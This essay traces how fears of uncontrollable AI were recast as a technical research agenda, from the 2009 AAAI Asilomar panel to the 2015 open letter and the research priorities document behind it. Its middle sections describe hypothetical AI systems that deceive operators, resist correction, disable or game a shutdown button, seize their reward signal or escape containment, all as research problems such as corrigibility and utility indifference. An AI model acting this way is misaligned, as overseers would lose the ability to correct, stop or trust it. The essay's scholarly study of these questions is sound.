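# Reframing AI risk as a technical research agenda to win mainstream acceptance

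## The 2009 panel, the 2015 letter and four explanations of the change

In 2009 a panel of leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) considered whether intelligent machines might one day escape human control. The panel was sceptical, and some of its members advised telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In January 2015 several panel members, including both chairs, signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Other signatories included the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that a machine much more intelligent than people could end human life.

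Between 2009 and 2015, people who feared such machines began to restate their fear as a list of technical research problems, alongside more ordinary concerns such as the reliability of self-driving cars. This restatement may have won the sceptics over, but three other things could also explain the change. AI improved a good deal over the same period, the two groups of people were not identical, and by late 2014 famous outsiders were talking about the subject in the newspapers. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants a profession to study a danger it thinks remote, because advocates can change how they describe the danger but can't bring about a breakthrough in machine vision.

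### Who convened the panel, and why

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979. It runs conferences and publishes a magazine, and its stated goals include improving public understanding of AI and guiding the people who plan and fund research. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as the society's president and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. The other members included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Andrew Ng and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun.

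Horvitz was responding to people outside the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had attracted a following in Silicon Valley by forecasting a "singularity", when machines would overtake people and change would become too fast to follow. Kurzweil looked forward to it, but Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect unnerving. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared the singularity to the Rapture and said the profession would have to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". The panel's formal charge was more open than his remark. AAAI asked members to separate myths from "potential realities" in people's anxieties and to consider whether rules constraining autonomous systems would be worthwhile.

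The members talked by phone and email for several months, then met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI lists 19 of the 25 as attendees. Six of them joined the chairs that July to brief colleagues at a large AI conference in Pasadena, and in August the chairs published an interim report of a few pages. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in a book on the singularity, still as an interim report (*Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*). Most of what outsiders know of the panel's views therefore comes from a short summary by its two chairs and from what members told journalists.

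### What the panel concluded

The panel worked in three subgroups. Milind Tambe led the one on shorter-term challenges. Its members wanted more research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. They also worried that criminals might build malware that learns about its victims over long periods and then acts in secret. David Waltz's subgroup dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly and unforeseen mistake, and how living with machines that imitate emotion affects people.

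David McAllester, head of a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested reaching out to people and organisations to explain that these radical outcomes were unlikely. It also suggested that scientists explain why they felt comfortable, describe the good that AI could do, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

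In the same passage, the members agreed, despite their doubts, that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing surprises. Verifying a system here means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that it cannot leave a specified range of behaviour. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its variants, since this technical work would help to show how likely one was and what risks it carried.

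In 2009, people who thought loss of control unlikely had already endorsed research relevant to it, which narrows what needs explaining. They had not put that research first in a public appeal, and what they told outsiders was mostly reassuring.

The panel's members also disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), an article in New Scientist, reported that they unanimously considered it possible in principle, but that their estimates ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Most doubted that there would be a runaway process in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked capable of producing a system that could improve itself. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich told Campbell. McAllester held nearly the opposite view. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity,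 describes a conversation in which he declined to name a date but said that machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He chaired the subgroup that proposed to reassure the public about such an event, though expecting very capable machines is compatible with thinking that people will stay in charge of them.

The advice drew criticism at the time. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who later signed the 2015 letter, objected in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010) that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He conceded that people might not lose control of such machines, but he worried about who would control them, and listed mass unemployment and robot armies serving dictators as dangers.

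### The limits of the Asilomar parallel

The organizers chose Asilomar deliberately. Biologists had met there in February 1975 to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues in July 1974 to stop such experiments until someone could assess the hazards, and researchers everywhere complied. The 1975 meeting recommended restarting the work under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued the next year.

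Horvitz and Selman wanted to evoke the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp as the one from 1975, but "the symbolism stops there", they wrote. The biologists had faced a sudden new power, and a halt to research was already in force. AI researchers faced no such halt, and their field had advanced gradually, at a pace many of them found disappointing. Some panel members thought that what urgency there was came from non-experts.

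That last difference probably matters most. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributed the success of the 1975 meeting to the public trust that scientists earned by raising the alarm about their own experiments. They also admitted reporters, who made up more than a tenth of the participants. The AI researchers met in private to consider an alarm that other people had raised, and they had no particular experiment to stop.

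### January 2015

In the first days of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a closed conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About a week later, an open letter on robust AI research became public, backed by more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CSER, is dated 11 January.

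### Terms

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, so that ability rises very fast. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual task will design better machines than people can, and those machines will design better ones still. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A person can also expect superintelligence but not an intelligence explosion, if they think progress will remain slow throughout.

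Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could follow from an intelligence explosion, but the definition does not require one, or even a superintelligence.

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress and what terms to use, without changing the underlying facts. A scientist can present much the same project as a way to keep a superintelligence in check or as a way to verify that an autonomous system stays within set limits. A colleague might fund the project under the second description even if they would laugh at the first.

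### Backing research and believing in the danger

The rest of this section relies on a distinction between risk belief and research endorsement. Risk belief is how likely and how near a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Research endorsement is public support for studying the problem, however likely the person thinks a catastrophe is.

A simple model shows how loosely they are connected. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives to catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the fraction of the risk that research could remove. Let *b* stand for whatever else the research would bring, such as more dependable cars and medical software, and *c* for the cost of endorsing it, in money and in reputation. A person who weighs these things will endorse the research when

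*p* × *r* × *L* + *b* > *c*.

Risk belief is one of five terms in the inequality. If *b* alone is larger than *c*, even someone who puts *p* at zero will sign, so an outsider can't infer anything about *p* from the signature. People don't do this calculation before signing a letter, and a person may sign because a friend asked. Still, the inequality shows why a long list of eminent names is weak evidence that the signatories are afraid.

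Horvitz, for example, signed the letter but said in a video later that month that he did not think people would lose control of AI systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. These positions are consistent, for reasons he had already given. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo setting out topics for a hundred-year programme of studies at Stanford, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Research might show how to lower the danger, or it might calm people by showing that the feared outcome is not feasible. In the second case, research would serve the purpose that the 2009 panel had given to outreach.

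The blogger Scott Alexander found the same overlap when he reviewed the statements of prominent researchers. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes his conclusion that sceptics and believers, though they disagreed about the danger, both wanted a few bright people to work on preliminary problems, without panic or bans. Alexander had picked researchers with strong public views, so his survey does not measure opinion in the field.

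### Four explanations

The explanations below can all be partly true, even of one person. They differ in what one should find in the record.

The **framing** explanation holds that beliefs about risk stay the same and the request changes. The new wording draws attention to *b* and lowers *c*, because a professor risks little by asking for reliable software. This explanation predicts that signers will still call loss of control unlikely, will give reasons for signing that a sceptic could share, and will balk at a text that asserts the danger outright. However, breaking a vague worry into problems that a graduate student could work on may also teach people that the problems are tractable. Anyone who learns this has revised *r*. They have changed their mind about the usefulness of research, though not about the danger, which is more than a response to wording.

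One explanation is that **new evidence** of AI's progress changed researchers' minds. If so, they should cite particular advances and expect human-level AI sooner than they did before. Selman gave this kind of account in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference. He recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Since then, he said, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. As the panel's co-chair, Selman was well placed to describe the mood in 2009. However, he did not count how many researchers had changed their minds, and they could believe human-level AI is nearer without believing that people will lose control of it. His slides also close with safeguards, provable constraints and "many interesting research opportunities",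 which is what one would expect if the framing explanation were right.

One possible explanation is that nobody changed their mind and the letter drew on different people. In that case, few panel members should be among the signers, and those few should be the ones who already took the idea seriously in 2009. The list of prominent signers on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) counts against this, since it includes the panel members Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Dietterich, and Dietterich had played down the singularity to a reporter. The explanation could still be partly right, because the many signers from outside the panel may never have shared its scepticism.

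**Outside pressure.** If publicity and money were responsible, the endorsement should follow them closely in time. The publicity fits. Elon Musk said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. City A.M.'s *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* contrasted these remarks with Horvitz's optimism. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) began by noting that luminaries had brought the subject into the public eye. The money fits less well, because the letter was already out when Musk announced his $10 million gift for research on 15 January 2015, a date recorded by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Horvitz had also taken his plan for the Stanford study to the university early in 2014, months before Musk's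 and Hawking's remarks.

The 2009 panel also poses a problem for this last explanation. Horvitz convened it because outsiders were speaking out about intelligent machines, and the researchers responded with reassurance. Outside pressure may well explain why they spoke up in both years, but it doesn't explain why they called for research so much more strongly in 2015.

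## How fears about superintelligence became research problems

The Future of Life Institute attached a much longer paper to the few paragraphs of the 2015 letter. This priorities document lists the research that the letter calls for. Of its three authors, Stuart Russell was probably the most influential among AI researchers, many of whom had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Daniel Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group in Oxford. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. The three men thanked Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, for feedback. AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel, published a later version in its magazine at the end of 2015.

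Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begin their paper with the benefits of AI, which they think might one day include the end of disease and poverty. They call the paper a "natural continuation" of efforts such as the 2009 panel, and they object to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI". They don't discuss machines that surpass people until halfway through.

### Four ways for a system to fail

The technical core of the paper is a list of four ways an AI system can fail to do what people want. The first two concern verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). The third concerns security, or how to prevent outsiders from manipulating the system. The fourth concerns control, or what people can do once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

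Verification means proving that a system has the properties it must have, which an engineer first writes down in a formal language. Programmers had already done this for some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify because ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings the designers know completely, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that they know only in part. Many AI systems also learn, so their behaviour keeps changing after the engineer has finished. Learning theory provides guarantees that a system will probably be approximately right after enough examples, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out that these mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even there need enormous numbers of examples.

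A theorem that verifies an AI system has this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ stands for assumptions about the world, such as "the road has lane markings", and ψ for requirements on behaviour, such as "the car stays in its lane". The system can do harm even if the proof is flawless. If snow covers the markings, φ is false and the theorem no longer applies. Or φ may be true and the system may satisfy ψ, but people hate the result because ψ was the wrong requirement.

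The paper illustrates a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Suppose the designers ask the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its container onto the floor. If the room holds ten units of dirt, a robot that cleans it once and stops scores ten. A robot that dumps the dirt and cleans it up again scores twenty, and after a hundred rounds it has scored a thousand, though the floor is no cleaner than after the first. It has met the requirement far better than the robot that stopped. No part of it has malfunctioned, so a proof that it meets the requirement would not reveal that the requirement is wrong.

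The remedy is to score the cleanliness of the floor, so that dumping dirt lowers the score. But somebody has to think of this, and no proof can confirm that they have thought of everything, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Even the improved requirement has a gap if the robot inspects the floor through a camera, since the robot could cover the lens and see no dirt.

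Security and control need less explanation, at least for present systems. As AI takes on more critical jobs, hackers have more targets, and they may use AI themselves. A self-driving car that cannot handle a situation has to return control to its driver, so engineers must work out when it should do this and how to make the handover safe.

### The same headings, twice

These four headings first appear among the short-term priorities, in a list that a reader could approve of without ever having heard of superintelligence. Economists might forecast which jobs AI will take over and in what order, or study whether a basic income would help. Lawyers might decide who is liable for self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the paper remarks, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The list also includes privacy,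 autonomous weapons and the professional ethics of computer scientists.

The same four headings then return under long-term priorities, where the authors have in mind systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a self-driving car's software stays within set limits | Prove that a system stays within limits after it has rewritten itself many times |
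| Validity | Decide what good behaviour means for a car in an emergency | Get a very capable system to learn what people value |
| Security | Detect intruders and malware | Build a container for a system that might itself do harm |
| Control | Hand a car back to its driver | Design a system that does not avoid shutdown |

Verification research carries over from the short term to the long term, because proofs about today's software components would help with any later system that contains them. In security, the short-term attacker is a person outside the system, but the long-term attacker may be the system itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that defending against attacks from within will raise "interesting and profitable questions" for computer security, which is mild wording for the problem of a machine that breaks out of its container. The meaning of "control" changes the most. In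 the short term, a driver can take over from a self-driving car in heavy rain without opposition, whereas the long-term problem concerns a system whose own choices work against the handover. A reader who accepts the word in its first sense may not notice how much more it covers three pages later.

### The technical agenda of 2014

Many of the long-term items had already appeared in blunter form in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Muehlhauser ran. The overview is dated 23 December, ten days before the Puerto Rico conference.

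Soares and Fallenstein's (2014) research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, starts from the danger of superintelligence. It argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. To avoid this, designers would have to build a system that reliably pursues the goals they give it, specify goals that are good, and make sure the system cooperates when they correct their inevitable mistakes.

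After these two pages, the agenda is mostly a series of short, labelled technical problems. A logician could work on many of them without any opinion about human extinction. One problem is how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. In a 1964 theory, Ray Solomonoff imagined a predictor that stands outside its environment, receives one bit at a time and guesses the next. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A real machine is part of what it is trying to predict, so it should consider only worlds in which it could exist. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or what "simpler" should mean within it. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that, to some people, the agenda sounds like generic theoretical AI research.

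Soares and Fallenstein chose topics with concrete problems on which somebody could make progress at once. Each topic also had to be neglected by other researchers and useful for making systems safe in particular, rather than more capable. They left out program verification, although they considered it crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put verification first, but their priorities document had to appeal to a whole profession, while Soares and Fallenstein wanted to direct a few researchers to problems nobody else was working on.

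Soares and Fallenstein use chess to defend working on the theory before anyone knew how to build such a machine. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method of playing it by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but it is hard to judge a shortcut without knowing the ideal method it approximates. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was unconvinced. In this commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety, and theory and capability would have to develop together.

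The priorities document cites MIRI's reports only in its long-term half, which proposes research on very capable machines. The reports cover self-modifying systems, decision theory, the alignment of values and several other topics. The text names the institute once, near the end, among groups whose approaches researchers might "extend or critique". The long-term half also cites earlier research by Horvitz and Russell, both members of the 2009 panel. Horvitz's work, from 1987, was on reasoning with limited computing power, and Russell wrote his paper with Andrew Ng in 2000.

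Both papers quote Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 prediction that people would refuse to accept autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". The priorities document uses it to support the case that AI needs safety research to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein quote it to say that they fear the opposite, that society will fail to reject unsafe systems. MIRI later removed the word "superintelligence" from its agenda's title, renaming it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

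### What the translation keeps and drops

The best-known fear is of a machine that nobody can switch off. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom had given a reason to expect one even if machines have no desire to live. A system that selects whichever actions best complete its task will tend to select actions that keep it running, because it can't complete the task if it is switched off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems without this tendency, and write that work on them "appears tractable and useful".

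Soares and Fallenstein describe a small version, the shutdown problem. The designers must find preferences that make a system shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. If the system expects a score of 10 for carrying on and 0 for shutting down, it gains by disabling the button. If the designers raise the shutdown score to 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button. At exactly 10, it gains from neither, which is roughly the idea behind "utility indifference", a technique that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed. Soares and Fallenstein call it a partial solution. One difficulty is that a system with nothing to gain or lose from the button also has no reason to keep it working.

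This version keeps the mechanism, a conflict between finishing a task and accepting correction. It omits how a machine might become powerful enough to resist correction and what would then happen to people.

Another fear is that a machine will carry out our wishes in a way we never intended. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer by kidnapping test subjects and covering the natural world with laboratories. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark make the same point using the law as an example. Nobody could write a formula that captures an entire body of law, and a literal version would work badly because legislators rely on people to apply laws flexibly. A capable enough system trained by reward may also seize control of the reward signal, much as the vacuum cleaner might cover its lens.

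They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Ng and Russell's paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers specify a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If someone walks past two bakeries in the rain to reach a third, the bread at the third is probably worth more to them than staying dry. Formally, the machine looks for a reward function *R* under which the observed behaviour earns at least as much as any alternative. Many functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero to everything, so the method needs further assumptions.

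This keeps the difficulty of saying what people want but drops the question of whose behaviour the machine should learn from. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a superintelligence under a few people's total control would be a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions, though they too largely set the philosophy aside. The inverse method also leaves open whether a machine that has worked out our wishes will act on them. Soares and Fallenstein note that people know evolution produced sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

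Researchers recast the intelligence explosion as a problem in logic. In this problem, a system will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old one has to establish that everything the new one proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the old version has to prove that its own formal system proves only true statements. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the straightforward approach fails. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark include it under long-term verification.

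The problem is whether a machine's safety carries over when it designs its successor. This keeps the idea of machines redesigning themselves but drops the assumption that they do it quickly. The logic is the same whether each redesign takes a second or ten years, so a researcher can work on the problem while thinking, as most of the 2009 panel did, that no runaway process is in sight.

The fear that a superintelligence will take what people need to live becomes a question about when gathering "fungible resources", such as information and freedom of action, is a system's best strategy, and how designers could make it less attractive. This question still covers the incentive to take resources, but it no longer mentions the people who would lose them. One suggestion is to have the system discount the future steeply. If it multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, a reward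 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and a long period of gathering resources may still be worthwhile. If it multiplies by 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps less than a thousandth of its value.

Leaving these things out is ordinary scientific practice. An engineer can ask what load would break a bridge without predicting that anyone will drive that load across it. Similarly, a researcher who solves one of these problems can show what would follow if a system had certain properties without taking a position on whether anyone will build such a system.

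### How likely is likely enough

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark return to the likelihood at the start of the long-term half, where they explain why the research is worth doing. Some AI researchers aim to build systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks. If they have a "non-negligible" probability of succeeding in the foreseeable future, research on keeping such systems safe is worth some money now. The probability needn't be high to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

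The paper adds that few researchers would say with great confidence that the probability is negligible, given the record of such predictions. It cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and an astronomer who mocked space travel. Both are examples of experts who expected too little, but AI researchers had a history of expecting too much, which led to the disappointment that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009.

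The paper argues only that there is a "non-negligible" probability that researchers will build such systems. A sceptic from the 2009 panel could easily accept this, since denying it would mean calling a long-term goal of some of their own colleagues hopeless for the foreseeable future. In the comparison with insurance, however, the fire corresponds to a catastrophe, and the probability of a catastrophe is roughly the probability that the systems are built multiplied by the probability that they then cause one. The paper gives no estimate of the second probability.

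Insurance also pays out when the house burns down, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be useless. Ng made this objection in 2015. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes him as saying that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, so he didn't see how anyone could "productively worry" about it. He was questioning *r*, the fraction of the risk that research could remove. If *p* is small and *r* is tiny, very little spending is justified.

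Still, the general principle is sound. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this principle against a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. The principle doesn't settle how much to spend, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask only for a modest amount. Their argument would not support halting AI research, which probably made it easier for AI researchers to accept.

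### A shortened quotation

The long-term half ends with a quotation from the 2009 report, used to support research on superintelligence and intelligence explosions. The quotation begins with the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and, after an ellipsis, continues with the panel's shared sense that more research on complex systems would be valuable.

The ellipsis in the extract omits part of Horvitz and Selman's sentence about scepticism, which said that the panel also doubted a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The extract also stops just before the subgroup's suggestion that scientists should tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

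The quotation appears under the heading of control, so it matters where it was cut. Immediately afterwards, the paper quotes Horvitz's 2014 memo for Stanford on the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems". A reader who had not seen the 2009 report would gather that the panel doubted an intelligence explosion and expressed no view on loss of control.

Deception is an unlikely motive. The 2015 paper kept the scepticism about an intelligence explosion, marked the omission and gave the reference. Its acknowledgements also thank Horvitz and Selman for feedback, and the two chairs knew what they had written. The cut may have been made only to save space. Even so, the extract changes the emphasis of the report. In 2009 the subgroup's scepticism and its support for research came with advice to reassure people, whereas in 2015 the same findings served as a reason to fund research.

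### Why "do-able" problems attract scientists

In 1987 the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who had studied cancer laboratories, argued that when choosing problems, scientists look for "do-able" ones, in which three levels of work fit together. The experiment has to be feasible, the laboratory needs the people and equipment for it, and funders and colleagues must want the result.

In her 1988 paper *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura used the idea to explain why an entire field suddenly changed direction. Scientists need to publish quickly to build their careers. A virologist told her that funders would not support a project that expected no progress within five years. From the late 1970s, molecular biologists offered their colleagues the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing "oncogenes", along with standard techniques for testing it. Researchers could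 start using both in their own laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The agency had only created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may be relabelling. Fujimura found that by 1984 people were joining mainly because others already had.

In this sense, "stop a superintelligence from killing everyone" is not do-able. No student could finish it, and no experiment would show that anyone had succeeded. "Find preferences that leave a system indifferent to its off switch" could be a chapter of a thesis. Fujimura also cites the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that a project wins support most easily when it is tailored to other people's interests. She adds that tailoring it separately for each group takes a lot of effort. In a list of research topics, it takes one paragraph per group,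 and the priorities document has paragraphs for economists, lawyers, security experts and logicians.

The comparison with cancer research has limits. The long-term half of the document had a theory of how goal-directed systems go wrong, but no equivalent of the standard laboratory techniques. Most of its problems called for logic or decision theory, and few researchers could test them on a system they already had. If Fujimura's account applies, the short-term topics should have attracted people first, while the long-term ones waited for experiments such as those *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed in 2016. Her account also concerns people who commit years of work and considerable money, whereas signing a letter takes a minute. Do-able problems help explain the signatures less directly. They address Ng's doubt about *r* by showing what researchers could start work on immediately, and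 they let a sceptic recommend the work to a student without embarrassment.

### Should near-term and long-term concerns go together?

Researchers have argued about the pairing ever since. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could strongly affect how things go with more capable systems, so anyone who worries about the long term should care about the present. People who work on current problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term.

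Another defence uses the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two legislators can vote for the same speed limit, one to save lives and the other to save fuel. *Bridging the gap* recommends this approach to AI policy for people who disagree about the long term. The 2015 letter looks like such an agreement, since Yudkowsky and Dietterich could both want better verification for different reasons. Such agreements are fragile, because the legislators' reasons will matter again if money runs short and they have to choose between road safety and fuel economy.

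Critics of long-term concerns think that this competition is already under way. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had received the talk of superintelligence poorly, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". His article appeared in October, almost two years after the letter, so the pairing had not persuaded everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) traces later versions of the objection. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies can look responsible by talking about distant catastrophes, and so escape pressure over harms they cause now. AlgorithmWatch takes a more moderate position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention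 that superintelligence gets while existing systems urgently need governance.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes and no less concerned about current harms. This is some evidence that concern about existential risk doesn't distract people from current harms. But grant committees have fixed budgets, so a committee that funds a project on corrigibility has less left for privacy research.

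Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the categories "near-term" and "long-term" because the labels mix together four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. An algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term by the first measure and long-term by the second. Researchers who sort concerns into these two groups may overlook such cases and misunderstand each other. For example, Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, their actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today.

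This criticism applies to the layout of the priorities document, which lists automation's effect on inequality as a short-term issue, though it could last for a century. The two lists placed long-term fears beside respectable short-term topics, but they also reinforced the division that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh later wanted to remove.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that safety and ethics researchers still work in silos, although they study closely related problems, such as how to see inside an opaque system. It attributes part of the gap to safety researchers treating alignment as a problem of control and ethicists treating it as one of justice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) recommends that the two groups begin from problems they share.

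In 2015 the shared problems came almost entirely from people concerned with controlling AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mention that automation may widen gaps of race, class and gender, but they do not list biased algorithms, which soon became a central concern of people who study AI's present harms. The near-term problems they listed alongside superintelligence were mostly problems that computer scientists already enjoyed working on, such as dependable cars and software that resists attack.

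## The open letter: what signing it committed people to

People signed the 2015 letter itself, not the priorities document attached to it. The Future of Life Institute drafted the letter, which was four paragraphs and fewer than 500 words long, and circulated it at the Puerto Rico conference.

### What the four paragraphs assert

The letter opens with a short history of AI. Signatories agree that the field has concentrated for some twenty years on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and that intelligence here means making good decisions, plans or inferences. By this definition, a machine can be intelligent without being conscious or wanting anything. The letter then lists recent successes in "component tasks" such as speech recognition, machine translation and robotic walking. Readers can accept that term whether or not they think the components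 will soon add up to a mind.

The signatories also affirm a "broad consensus" that AI research "is progressing steadily" and that its effect on society will probably grow, but they don't say how fast or towards what. The drafters give an economic reason to expect progress to continue. Once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, so companies invest more and the technique improves again. Money drives this feedback loop, which doesn't require any machine to design its successor. Even "steadily" was open to dispute. Arguing against people who expect superintelligence, the Gothenburg academics Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) wrote in *AI Dangers* that AI advances in irregular and often unexpected spurts.

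The open letter calls the benefits "huge" because human intelligence produced everything civilisation has to offer. It describes this intelligence as "magnified by the tools AI may provide", which makes AI an instrument and leaves the thinking to people. It calls an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable", which is a very weak hope. If intelligence can do all that, a great deal of it could presumably also do great harm if the wrong people controlled it or nobody did, but the letter leaves readers to infer this.

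The signatories mention danger only as "potential pitfalls", without naming any. They want research on avoiding these pitfalls "because of the great potential of AI", so their case for caution rests on the benefits that people might otherwise lose.

The largest concession is probably in the third paragraph. It describes work on the benefits of AI as "a significant expansion of the field", which had so far dealt mostly with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". Signing meant agreeing that what a system is for, and whether it does what people want, are questions for AI research itself. The letter also claims the 2009 panel as a forerunner with the same motives. This simplifies the motive Horvitz gave at the time, when he told The New York Times that the profession would have to answer the enthusiasts.

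The signatories recommend "expanded research" to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, but don't say how much research or who should pay for it. The recommendation ends with the demand that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is easy to agree with as long as "we" is left undefined.

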